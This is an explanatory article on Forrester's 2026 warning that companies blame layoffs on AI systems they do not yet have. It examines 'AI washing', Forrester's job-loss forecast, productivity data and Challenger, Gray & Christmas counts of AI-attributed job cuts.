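# Forrester's warning that companies justify layoffs with AI they do not have

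## What does it mean to lay people off because of AI?

Forrester is a research and advisory firm for company leaders. J. P. Gownder, a vice president and principal analyst there, has studied for more than a decade how AI and automation change jobs, according to Forrester's profile. In January 2026, Gownder wrote that companies asking Forrester how to replace staff with AI almost never have an AI system ready to do the work. The Forbes article *The Dirty Secret Behind AI Layoffs, According To Forrester* (Castrillon, 2026) brought the remark to a wider public in April.

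Whether the remark is right depends partly on what "because of AI" means. A job cut is AI-attributed when the employer names AI as a reason for it, whatever the true cause. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find work, counts such cuts in the United States. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count reflects the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what drove each cut. At least four different situations can lead to the same announcement.

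### One support desk, four situations

A hypothetical software company has 200 support workers, who each close 200 customer requests a month, or 40,000 in total. The company announces that it is cutting 50 of these jobs "as we adopt AI". At their old pace, the remaining 150 workers can close 30,000 requests a month, which leaves 10,000 unaccounted for.

Suppose first that an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, such as finding an order and refunding it) has closed those 10,000 requests every month since the previous autumn. AI caused this cut in the plainest sense, because the company would need the 50 people back if it switched the agent off. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, the post with Gownder's remark, mentions that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, made a similar claim about some of that company's layoffs.

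Now suppose the company has only signed a contract for the agent, and its managers expect the software to handle 10,000 requests a month by Christmas. If they cut the jobs in March anyway, this is an anticipatory layoff. Until the agent works, customers wait longer or the remaining 150 people work faster. AI is still a cause, but only through what managers believe about it. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports from a survey of executives that companies were cutting staff on this kind of expectation. Hewlett-Packard's plans were similarly forward-looking. Its chief executive, Enrique Lores, told investors in November 2025 of an "opportunity to embed AI into HP" that would lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts over the coming years, according to Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer 'AI-Washing'?*.

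A company may also cut the desk to pay for AI somewhere else. If each of the 50 jobs costs $60,000 a year, the cut frees $3 million, which the company spends on engineers and computing power for a new AI product. Nobody plans to automate customer support, so it gets slower. University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026) distinguishes staff cuts that AI makes possible from staff cuts that fund AI, and puts Meta in the second group. In March 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to lay off up to a fifth of its workforce while committing $600 billion to data centres and to hiring AI researchers. Atlassian, an Australian software company, laid off about 1,600 people that month, and its co-founder Mike Cannon-Brookes wrote that the aim was to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales", according to TechTarget's *Is AI replacing jobs?*. Andy Challenger,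 of the outplacement firm, said in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles".

Finally, AI may be only the stated reason for an ordinary cost cut. The company may have lost customers, leaving the desk with only 30,000 requests, or it may have moved 10,000 requests to a contractor in a cheaper country. Either way, it would have cut the 50 jobs even if chatbots didn't exist.

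Companies often cut jobs partly because of AI and partly for other reasons. The agent might cover ten of the 50 jobs, while falling sales account for the rest. In November 2026 the airline Qantas announced that it would cut 850 jobs and outsource some corporate functions, as part of what it presented as an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. In the Reuters report *Australian companies face 'AI washing' claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*, Jose and Chen (2026) quote Uri Gal of the University of Sydney Business School, who says the work goes first to Accenture, mainly in India, and AI is supposed to transform it afterwards. Qantas therefore seems to be offshoring the work now in the hope of automating it later.

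Gownder asked clients whether they had a "mature, vetted AI app ready to fill in those jobs". A "no" rules out a deployed system as the reason for the layoffs, but it does not show which of the other explanations holds. A manager who sincerely expects the software by Christmas would have to answer no, and so would one who needed a respectable excuse. The answer can also change. A company that said no in January 2026 may have a working system by December, and its earlier layoffs would then look as if AI had replaced the staff, even though the company had no such system when it sent the notices.

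### Pilot and deployment

It can be hard to tell whether an AI system is already doing the work. A pilot is a limited trial of a system, whereas a deployed system handles regular work. On the support desk, a pilot might have an agent draft replies to 500 password questions a month while five volunteers read every draft before it goes out and an engineer from the supplier fixes whatever breaks. Even if the results are excellent, managers learn little from them about the other 39,500 requests, because somebody picked password questions for being easy. The success rate also leaves out the hours the volunteers spend checking.

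Once the company deploys the agent, the agent has to handle whatever customers send, at any hour, with access to real accounts. Someone must already have tested what happens when the agent refunds the wrong person, and staff must take over the requests it cannot finish. Moving from trial to deployment can take a long time, and some pilots are never deployed.

A company that is still piloting AI in customer service can truthfully announce that it uses AI there, so the announcement is weak evidence that AI can replace 50 jobs. TechSpot described the criticism of AI layoffs as applying to tools that "aren't yet operating at scale" or have not taken over the specific tasks that the company is eliminating. Forrester's requirement of a "mature, vetted" application is the same standard. When Gownder set it in January 2026, the agents on the market were, in the post's words, "more agent-ish" than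 agentic. They are considerably more capable now, so more companies may be able to meet a standard that few met then.

### Tasks and jobs

Even a fully deployed AI system takes over tasks, and as Forrester puts it, "workflows and tasks aren't jobs". A job combines many tasks, so a support agent may answer routine questions but also work out why a payment failed, calm a customer who has lost a week's data and write up bugs for the engineers.

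An AI agent can handle a quarter of a company's requests without doing a quarter of the work. Suppose 200 people handle 40,000 requests a month, and the company lays off 50 of them because its agent now closes 10,000 requests. If the agent gets the easy ones, and each takes a fifth of the average time, then it has taken over only a twentieth of the work, or ten jobs. The company still needs the work that the other 40 people did.

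Time savings are also hard to turn into job cuts when they are spread thinly across a team. *Forget Layoffs*, from Gartner, another research and advisory firm, estimates that teams that deploy AI save five hours per person per week. For 200 people, that is 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time jobs on paper. But Gartner found that most of the saved time went into tasks that added no value, and that the gains were not enough to produce net job cuts. To cut those 25 jobs, a manager would have to combine the hours saved across 200 people's weeks and reassign the remaining work. The estimate appears alongside layoff data for the first half of 2025, so it predates the current generation of agents and may well be low today.

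Gownder's cautionary example is radiology. In 2016 the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since then. One clinic's staffing is thin evidence about a whole profession and doesn't measure how good the software became, but it shows that a forecast about a job's central task can be a poor guide to how many people will do the job. In a 2026 report quoted by Forkast, the consulting firm BCG also distinguished changes to jobs from job losses. It expected AI to reshape 50 to 55% of US jobs within a few years and potentially eliminate 10 to 15% over five years.

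AI can lead to layoffs without being able to do anyone's entire job. If software took over a quarter of each person's work, 150 people could do what 200 did before, even though the software could not fully replace any one of them. Economists therefore tend to model automation task by task. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) takes this approach. It notes that new tasks and occupations have historically offset the automated ones, and treats whether they will do so again as an open question. For the support desk, the task-by-task view means that pointing out that AI cannot do the whole job does little to rebut a company's claim that AI made its layoffs possible, and that the company does little to prove this claim by saying that AI handles a quarter of its requests.

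### What an outsider would need to see

The records that would settle the matter are mostly internal. Some of them leave traces in public.

| Situation at the support desk | Internal record that would show it | Public sign |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed system does the work | Months of logs, from before the cut, of requests the agent closed without human help, with few customers returning | The agent was live for all customers before the announcement |
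| Anticipatory layoff | Pilot results, and a launch date later than the cut | Future tense in the announcement; longer waits afterwards |
| The cut frees money for AI | A budget that moves the saved salaries to computing or AI staff | Higher AI spending in the accounts; adverts for AI engineers |
| AI is only the stated reason | A savings target older than any AI plan; a contractor's invoices | Falling sales; adverts for support staff in another country |

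No public sign is decisive on its own. A company with an excellent agent also spends more on AI, and a company with falling sales may have an excellent agent too. Dates help most, because an outsider who knows only when the system began doing regular work and when the company decided on the cut can tell whether the layoff followed deployment or anticipated it.

It is often easier to find out where the work goes next. Gal's objection to the Qantas plan can be raised without seeing anyone's logs. If AI makes the jobs redundant, why hand the work to other people first? The company may have a legitimate reason, such as the contractor being better at installing the software, but it should then explain when the contractor's own staff will become unnecessary.

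Outsiders can also check whether the employer can name the work that AI changes. Human Resources Director says a plan that cannot do this "looks a lot like plain cost cutting". In the same publication, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, advises employers to define a specific problem, set measures of success and compare AI with the existing way of working. Magrini meant this as advice on adopting AI well, but a company that had followed it would also have the evidence an outsider wants: how long requests took before and after the AI agent was introduced, and how many staff hours it saved.

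### How "AI washing" came to be about layoffs

A false or inflated claim of this kind is usually called "AI washing". The phrase began as a complaint about products. Gartner (2017) used it to describe software vendors that applied the AI label "a little too indiscriminately", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. At the time, more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI vendors or said their products used AI.

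In March 2024 the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had advertised that it fed client data into AI that could predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC found that it had no such capability. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, called such false claims "AI washing".

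People began applying the term "AI washing" to layoffs in 2025 and early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* traces the suspicion to London School of Economics research from the first half of 2025, but that research found agricultural companies claiming to use AI when they did not, which is the term's older sense. By November 2025, CNBC was questioning layoff announcements, and Forrester applied the term to them in January 2026. It then spread quickly. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* notes that even Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used it and agreed that some companies were blaming unrelated layoffs on AI. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) gives "redundancy washing" as another name.

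People use "AI washing" to mean different things. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, the press release for the January forecast, defines it as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". A month later, in *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'* for Fortune, Zillman (2026) took Forrester's term to cover both using AI to justify cuts made for other reasons and cutting too early in the expectation of gains from AI. By November, Jose and Chen were defining it as attributing layoffs to AI tools when the main cause may be broader cost-cutting, such as moving jobs offshore.

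The broad use of "AI washing" treats misleading statements and bad bets as the same thing. It is more useful to keep the term for overstating AI's role, which in a layoff means giving AI as the reason when something else is the main cause. A company that blames AI for cutting support jobs when it has sent the work to a contractor is a clear case. Managers who cut jobs and say openly that they expect an AI agent to do the work by Christmas may be reckless, but they are AI washing only if they pretend it already works. A company that cuts 50 support jobs to pay for AI engineers is being honest if it gives that as the reason, but misleading if it tells those workers that software has taken over their work.

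## What exactly did Forrester say, and what does it rest on?

Forrester's warning is four sentences near the top of a blog post that Gownder wrote to introduce a longer study, *The Forrester AI Job Impact Forecast, US, 2025–2030*. The study's co-author is Michael O'Grady, Forrester's principal forecast analyst. Only Forrester's clients can download the study, so most other people know it through the post, a press release and news coverage. These usually present the warning and the forecast together, but Gownder based the warning on conversations with clients, while the forecast is calculated from data on occupations.

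### From client calls to headlines

In Forrester's post, Gownder says clients tell the firm some version of the same story every week. Their chief executive has said the company is laying off 20% of its staff and replacing them with AI, and they ask, "how do we do that?" Forrester's analysts then ask whether the company has a mature, vetted application ready for those jobs. "Nine out of 10 times" the answer is no, Gownder writes, "and they haven't even started". Gownder infers that most of the layoffs are financially driven and that AI is "just the scapegoat, at least today".

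The companies in this account are clients that came to Forrester for help. Forrester's press release of 13 January 2026 instead refers to "many companies announcing AI-related layoffs", which is a different group. A client may ask about a cut it has not announced, and a company can announce AI layoffs without ever speaking to Forrester. Forrester was at least more cautious about numbers in the release, where it wrote "many" and left out the nine-in-ten figure.

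Later versions applied the figure to the wider group of companies announcing AI layoffs. Visionary Marketing's *AI Job Impact in the US*, based on an interview with Gownder about the forecast, quotes him as saying that "nine out of ten companies announcing AI layoffs" have no mature AI ready. The next sentence of the quotation matches the blog post word for word, so this looks like a shortened version of the post rather than a second, broader finding. ITPro's *A new study claims AI will destroy 10.4 million roles* quotes the original passage almost in full, including the part about clients.

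In the Forbes article of 27 April, Castrillon wrote that Gownder had "recently said" that nine out of ten "companies announcing AI-driven layoffs" lack mature systems ready to "fully replace those roles". Gownder had made the remark about three months earlier. "Fully replace" is also a stricter test than his "fill in", since AI can make layoffs possible without fully replacing anyone.

IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs* says Gownder's team "spent months asking a simple question" of companies that announced such layoffs, which makes a remark about client calls sound like a survey. Its statement that the AI capability "simply does not exist" in nine out of ten cases is closer to the original, because Gownder had said that these clients had not even started. The article discusses job cuts at Nike, Meta and Microsoft, in the same order as Castrillon, but doesn't indicate that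 Forrester questioned any of the three. Every version of the figure goes back to one analyst's account of what clients say, so finding it in several places doesn't mean that several people have confirmed it.

### What the callers can show about other companies

Gownder's post does not give the number of conversations, their dates or the exact wording of the analysts' question. "Nine out of ten times" may not be a count, since people also use the phrase to mean "almost always". If it is a count, Gownder was counting conversations, so a client who called three times would be counted three times.

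The larger problem is that companies with working AI have less reason to ask Forrester how to replace staff with it. Suppose 100 companies announce AI layoffs. Forty have a working system and never call Forrester. The other 60 call, and 54 of them have nothing ready. Forrester's analysts would then hear "no" from nine in ten callers, as Gownder reports, but only 54% of all the companies would lack the AI they had cited.

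The 90% figure could also be too low, because a company that names AI purely as an excuse doesn't need to call for advice on replacing staff with it. If the 40 companies that never called were all of this kind, 94 of the 100 would have no working system. If a share *c* of companies call, and a share *x* of the others have no working AI, the overall share without it is 0.9*c* + *x*(1 − *c*). Gownder's remark gives no information about *x*, so the overall share could be anywhere from 54% to 94% with 60 callers in 100, and from 9% to 99% with ten.

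Gownder's claim that "most of the layoffs" are financially driven also depends on how many jobs each company cut, not just on the share of companies without AI, and the post has no figures on the size of the cuts. Suppose that the 54 companies without AI each cut 100 jobs, while the 46 with a working system each cut 500. About four in five of the 28,400 people who lost their jobs would then have worked for a company whose AI was ready.

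Missing software alone also doesn't show a financial motive. Clients who ask "how do we do that?" seem to intend to replace the staff with AI, which would make their layoffs anticipatory but badly prepared. A company that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to ask. However, in the interview with Visionary Marketing, Gownder described companies that fire people "because of AI" and three weeks later hire a team in India, where labour is cheaper. This supports the scapegoat explanation for those companies, but Gownder did not say how many there were.

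Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*, a post for business marketers, supports the same argument with the company's 2025 State of AI Survey. In the survey, 75% of business leaders agreed that AI isn't a replacement for employees, yet 58% had slowed hiring until they knew more about how AI would affect their operations. The post treats this as a sign that executives use AI as cover for cuts they wanted anyway. But a manager who doubts that AI can replace people may still sensibly wait before hiring more of them, and the post does not separate leaders who had cut jobs from those who had not. It also mentions that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had deployed AI agents in its finance department that were already displacing workers, so Forrester knew of at least one apparent exception.

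Gownder's remark is still useful evidence, because clients who want practical help have little reason to tell an adviser that their AI is ready when it isn't, whereas an executive speaking to investors may well want to exaggerate. If Forrester heard this story every week, it was not a rare mistake for a chief executive to order AI layoffs before anyone had begun to build the AI. An announcement of AI layoffs in early 2026 was therefore not enough to show that AI was doing the work, though we can't tell from the remark how often it was.

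The answers also imply a long wait. According to Visionary Marketing, a company needs 18 to 24 months to set up an AI system that performs the tasks, "if it works at all", in Gownder's words. On that estimate, a client that started from nothing in January 2026 would have a working system between July 2027 and January 2028. One that started a year earlier would have it between July 2026 and January 2027, so its answer may have changed by December.

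Forrester also has a commercial interest in this warning. Gownder ends his post by inviting readers to set up a "guidance session" and advises companies to invest in "AIQ", Forrester's own measure of how ready employees are to use AI. According to UC Today's article on Forrester's second AIQ report, 16% of employees across five countries had a high score in 2025, although more than 80% of companies had deployed at least some AI tools. This is compatible with Gownder's nine in ten, because an office chatbot counts as a deployed tool but isn't ready to take over anyone's job. Telling companies that they are cutting too early and should train their staff helps Forrester sell such advice. Forrester could presumably also make money by helping clients automate faster, so its interest doesn't prove that the warning is slanted. But it is a good reason to want the numbers behind "nine out of ten",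 which Forrester has not published.

### The forecast that came with the warning

Gownder and O'Grady forecast that AI and automation will eliminate 6.1% of US jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. They attribute half of the loss to generative AI, including agents built on it. According to Dataconomy, the forecast also covers physical robots, business process automation and robotic process automation (software that follows fixed rules to do routine office work, such as copying data between programs). In its headline, ITPro attributes all 10.4 million job losses to AI, but robots and rule-based software would cause some of them.

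Forrester's calculation starts from O*NET, a US government database that describes the skills and tasks of more than 800 occupations. Gownder told Visionary Marketing that the analysts compare these skills and tasks with what AI can do now and is projected to do, and predict more job losses where AI and automation affect more of the work.

The difficult step is estimating how many jobs will be lost from the tasks AI affects. If AI takes over a fifth of the work in an occupation that employs a million people, employers might cut 200,000 jobs. They might instead keep everyone and produce more, or lower their prices and attract so many new customers that they need extra staff. The analysts cannot tell from a list of tasks which will happen, so they need a further assumption, which Gownder's public description of the method does not include.

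The basic arithmetic is sound. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put total employment at 170.0 million jobs in 2024 in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), and 6.1% of that is 10.4 million, or about 2.1 million jobs a year over five years. Gownder compares the total with the 8.7 million jobs the US lost in the Great Recession, but adds that the numbers aren't directly comparable. Recession losses are cyclical, whereas Forrester expects jobs lost to AI and automation to be gone permanently.

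Forrester's press release wrongly describes the 10.4 million roles as "6% of total US job losses". That would put total losses at 173 million, which is more than all the jobs in the country. The subheading of the same release correctly refers to 6% of jobs. ITPro repeated the mistake, which makes the forecast sound much milder than it is. At 6% of job losses, AI would be a minor cause among many, whereas 6.1% of jobs is about one job in 16.

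It is less clear whether Forrester's figure of 10.4 million lost jobs already subtracts the new jobs that will appear by 2030. Visionary Marketing calls the figure a "net job loss", which would leave about 160 million jobs. That would be hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, in which employment grows from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. If Forrester means a gross loss, both forecasts can be right as long as the economy creates more than 10.4 million other jobs in the same period.

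The BLS expects much smaller losses than Forrester in the occupations most at risk. It projects the largest loss of any major group in office and administrative support, at 752,100 jobs over ten years. The bureau says it generally adjusts for new technologies conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of lasting change. Its lower numbers therefore partly reflect its method and are weaker evidence against Forrester than they first appear.

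### What changed since 2023

Forrester published an earlier version of the forecast in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. BigDATAwire (2023) reported that Forrester expected automation and AI to replace 4.9% of US jobs by 2030, with generative AI responsible for 30% of the loss, or 2.4 million jobs. In a podcast about that forecast, Forrester said that generative AI would influence another 11.08 million jobs, or 6.9%. TechSpot explained that "influenced" meant existing workers would retrain and use generative AI in their daily work. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones.

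| US jobs by 2030 | 2023 forecast | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to AI and automation | 4.9% (about 7.9 million) | 6.1% (10.4 million) |
| Lost through generative AI | 1.5% (2.4 million) | about 3% (about 5.2 million) |
| Lost through other AI and automation | about 3.4% (about 5.5 million) | about 3% (about 5.2 million) |
| Influenced by generative AI | 6.9% (11.08 million) | 20% (about 34 million) |

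Generative AI accounts for the whole increase in expected job losses. Its contribution more than doubled, while that of robots and other software hardly changed. The new forecast also covers a shorter period, because it starts in 2025, so the expected pace of job loss has risen more than the total has.

In his post, Gownder calls the 20% of jobs that AI will strongly influence a "nearly fourfold increase" on 2023. The increase from the podcast's 6.9% is only about threefold. Gownder may have used a narrower 2023 figure for strongly influenced jobs, but the post doesn't include one.

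The post also says that AI will influence 3.25 times as many jobs as it replaces. This ratio isn't directly comparable with Forrester's 2023 ratio of 4.5, because it counts jobs lost to every kind of automation, and the older one counted only those lost to generative AI. Calculated the old way, the new ratio is between six and seven, with about 34 million jobs influenced and 5.2 million lost. Forrester has therefore raised its estimate of how many jobs AI will influence even more sharply than its estimate of how many it will eliminate.

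### Few AI layoffs now, millions of lost jobs by 2030

Gownder called AI a scapegoat for most of the layoffs and, in the same post, forecast the loss of 10.4 million jobs. These claims are compatible, partly because much of the forecast has little to do with the AI layoffs in the news. According to *What Jobs Are Most at Risk From Generative AI Automation* (2023), Forrester expected generative AI to replace 90,000 US jobs in 2023, 9.3% of that year's losses to AI and automation. That implies it expected robots and other software to replace nearly 880,000 more. The half of the new forecast that doesn't involve generative AI comes to about a million jobs a year, so it mostly continues a trend that Forrester already saw in 2023.

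The half that comes from generative AI would require an increase from 90,000 jobs in 2023 to an average of about a million a year. Gownder's post gives two reasons to expect faster progress. Agents let companies build more accurate applications for specific problems, and the successes and failures of earlier investments have shown how to get better results. A company may need up to two years to build a system, so a company that had none in January 2026 could still replace staff well before 2030, which the phrase "at least today" allows for.

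Jobs can also disappear without a layoff, such as when an employer doesn't replace people who leave. The slower hiring in Forrester's survey could reduce employment this way without anyone announcing it as an AI job cut. But some announced cuts may not be permanent. Forrester predicted that employers would quietly reverse over half of the layoffs they attribute to AI.

The job losses may also come in bursts. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, a few years with few layoffs would be weak evidence against either forecast.

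Forrester's argument against a much larger wave of job losses is about productivity, or output per hour of work. "You cannot see a job apocalypse without aggregate productivity going up," Gownder told Visionary Marketing. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units, and AI takes over the work of 20 of them. If output stays the same, the remaining 80 people produce 1.25 units each, a 25% rise in output per worker. Spread over five years, that is 4.6% a year on top of normal growth. Output per worker would still rise if the other 20 found new jobs, because they would add to total output.

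Gownder saw nothing of that size in the data. According to the interview, annual US productivity growth was 2.7% between 1947 and 1973, 1.8% in the current business cycle, and 2.2% since the release of ChatGPT. The 1.8% figure was slightly low, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 2.0% for the current cycle in its release for the third quarter of 2025. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

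The argument is also consistent with the data published since then. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annual productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.1%, which is higher than the 1.5% of the previous cycle but the same as the average since 1947. The bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the same rate for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6% for that quarter alone, but quarterly rates vary a lot, and the rate was 5.2% a year earlier.

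Forrester's own forecast requires far less extra productivity growth than a job apocalypse would. If 6.1% of jobs disappear and output does not fall, output per worker has to rise by 6.5%, or about 1.3% a year over five years. The half of the job losses that comes from generative AI requires only about 0.6% a year. Productivity growth since 2019 has exceeded the previous cycle's rate by about that much, but the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT, and the BLS lists many other influences on productivity, from capital investment to managers' skill. The figures therefore neither confirm nor rule out a loss on the scale that Forrester predicts.

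Mass replacement of workers would be harder to miss in productivity data than the early effects of computers, when companies bought the machines and got little measurable output from them. If millions fewer people produce the same output, output per worker rises automatically. That increase could be missing from the data only if output fell too, or if the official figures badly mismeasured it. The economist Robert Solow observed in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Gownder thinks this is true of AI today. "It just isn't there," he said in an interview quoted by Futurism.

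Productivity data cannot be used to test the remark about nine in ten clients, however. If AI replaced 100,000 US workers in a year, that would be 0.06% of all jobs, and output per worker would rise by about the same percentage. That rise would be too small to detect in a series whose annualised growth went from 0.8% to 3.6% within three quarters of 2026. The only way to find replacement on that scale is to examine the job cuts themselves.

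## How many job cuts do employers blame on AI?

Employers in the United States gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, about 21% of the 692,510 total. International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) takes the AI figure from the latest count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In the same months of 2025, the figure was 54,694, or 5%. The count relies on the reasons employers give, so how closely it reflects AI's real effect depends on whether those reasons are accurate and on how the firm compiles the data.

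### What goes into the count

Challenger's researchers use public statements and government filings to track layoffs, according to the trade publication HR Dive. They record how many jobs each employer plans to cut, where, in which industry and for what reason. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that publishes guides to economic data, says the figures are based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments.

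An announced job cut is a plan that may take years to carry out. If an employer spreads a reduction over several years, Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the announced figure, according to a note in its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). The planned cuts may include vacancies the employer no longer wants to fill, or hiring it has called off, as CME Group (2025) points out, and they may never happen if circumstances change. Challenger also doesn't subtract new hires from the cuts. It counted 75,321 announced cuts in November 2026, when US employment fell by only 6,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

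Challenger lists each job cut under only one reason. In its August report, the cuts listed by reason add up to the month's total of 52,881. This makes layoffs with mixed causes hard to classify. For example, a company might cut 50 support jobs, ten because of an AI agent and 40 because of falling sales. Challenger would overcount AI cuts by 40 if it filed all 50 under AI, and undercount them by ten if it filed all 50 under falling demand.

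Two cases from July 2026 show how Challenger, Gray & Christmas labels job cuts. Visa said it would cut 7% of its staff in an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger attributed those cuts to AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses who reviewed whether patients' care was necessary, after it adopted software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, but hospital leaders called that claim misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but the hospital did not make clear which product it was using. Challenger therefore put the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for cuts that an employer blames mainly on new technology while only alluding to AI.

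The firm's rule is reasonable for counting stated reasons, but it oddly excludes the nurses from the AI total, though they lost their jobs after new software arrived, and includes Visa's cuts, though the company was describing what AI would do to its work. An employer that mentions AI is counted whether its system is in use, on order or irrelevant to the cuts, so the total mixes all four situations that can lie behind an AI layoff.

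### The monthly figures

Challenger has counted AI separately as a reason for job cuts since 2023. It recorded about 17,000 AI-attributed cuts in the first two years, then 54,836 in 2025, including 31,039 in October. The table draws on the firm's reports, Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) for March 2026, and CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* for April. Where no monthly AI figure was available, the table uses the difference between two running totals.

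| Period | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 744,308 | 75 | 0.01% |
| July–August 2025 | 148,054 | 10,300 | 7% |
| September 2025 | 54,064 | 7,000 | 13% |
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 35,553 | 142 | 0.4% |
| January–February 2026 | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% |
| March 2026 | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
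| April 2026 | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August 2026 | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September 2026 | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Gownder wrote the remark about nine in ten clients in January 2026, just after a month in which employers attributed 142 job cuts to AI. Two thirds of all the AI-attributed cuts in Challenger's count came after the end of 2025, so anything Forrester's analysts had learned from clients by the time he wrote came before most of these layoffs.

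AI was the most common reason employers gave for job cuts every month from March to July, by which time the running total of cuts attributed to AI had reached 112,713. Employers then blamed AI for about 8,700 cuts in August, September and October combined, fewer than in July alone. In November, the number was more than 16 times October's.

Employers in more industries also began citing AI. In July Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that AI-related cutting had been "limited outside of the Tech sector". The firm had found only one case in health care, 39 jobs at a Californian telehealth company in October 2025. By November he saw consumer products makers and insurers citing AI too, and tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

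### Why the numbers jump

AI-attributed job cuts fell 97% between May and October 2026, although AI did not become that much less useful. A company can prepare an AI system for a year and then cut hundreds of jobs in one day, so the totals would vary even if AI were really replacing workers. But if hundreds of employers were doing this at different times, the peaks and troughs should largely even out. Swings this large suggest that a few big announcements make up much of the AI total.

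October 2025 shows how much one employer's stated reason can affect the AI count. Employers announced nearly 450 layoff plans that month, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025), or about 340 jobs per plan. But warehousing companies announced 47,878 cuts, up from 984 in September. The report also lists 46,710 cuts in Georgia, so most of the warehousing jobs were probably in a single plan by an employer there. Cost-cutting, with 50,437 jobs, was the only category large enough to contain a plan of that size. Yet in its commentary on the warehousing cuts, the firm mentions "automation-driven restructuring" as well as overcapacity. If the employer had cited AI in its statement, the AI figure for October 2025 could have been about 78,000 instead of 31,039.

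The jump in November 2026 may have a similar explanation. Ohio accounted for 15,790 of that month's cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble, which is based there, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. If that plan makes up much of the November figure, many of the jobs counted as cut will still exist in 2027 or 2028.

Totals for longer periods are somewhat more reliable, because the month in which a company publishes its plans matters less. Even so, April, May and November account for 57% of the AI-attributed cuts in 2026. Different wording in a handful of press releases could have noticeably changed the annual total.

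### A larger share of a smaller total

Employers announced 41% fewer job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, while the share they attributed to AI rose from about 5% to 21%. Part of that increase comes from the smaller total. If employers had announced as many cuts as in 2025, the same 142,393 AI-attributed cuts would have made up 12% of the total.

Most of the fall in the total is unrelated to AI. By October 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had led to 293,753 announced cuts to the federal workforce and its contractors. Government cuts then fell by 92% in 2026, as Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in December. Among private and non-profit employers, announced cuts fell by roughly 22%, and AI's share more than tripled there too, from about 6% to 21%.

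Employers blame AI for far more job cuts than they did a year ago, but they are announcing fewer job cuts overall. The layoffs blamed on AI therefore were not simply added to an unchanged number of other layoffs. Employers could still be right to blame AI, because it could be replacing some workers while layoffs for other reasons decline.

### Cuts that are missing from the count

In the first half of 2025, Challenger attributed 75 cuts to AI and about 20,000 to technology-related reasons such as automation. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that some AI cuts were probably counted in the second group instead, because companies sometimes "don't want press on it".

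The wording then changed almost completely. By September 2025 the "possibly AI" category had reached 20,219 job cuts for the year, and it did not grow in October. From January to August 2026 it contained 12, the same number as the nursing posts at Montefiore. Over the same two years, AI-attributed cuts rose from almost none to more than 100,000. Some of this rise must come from employers saying "AI" where they would once have said "new technology". If all 20,219 earlier cuts were due to AI, AI cuts rose by 90% between the first 11 months of 2025 and those of 2026, rather than by the published 160%.

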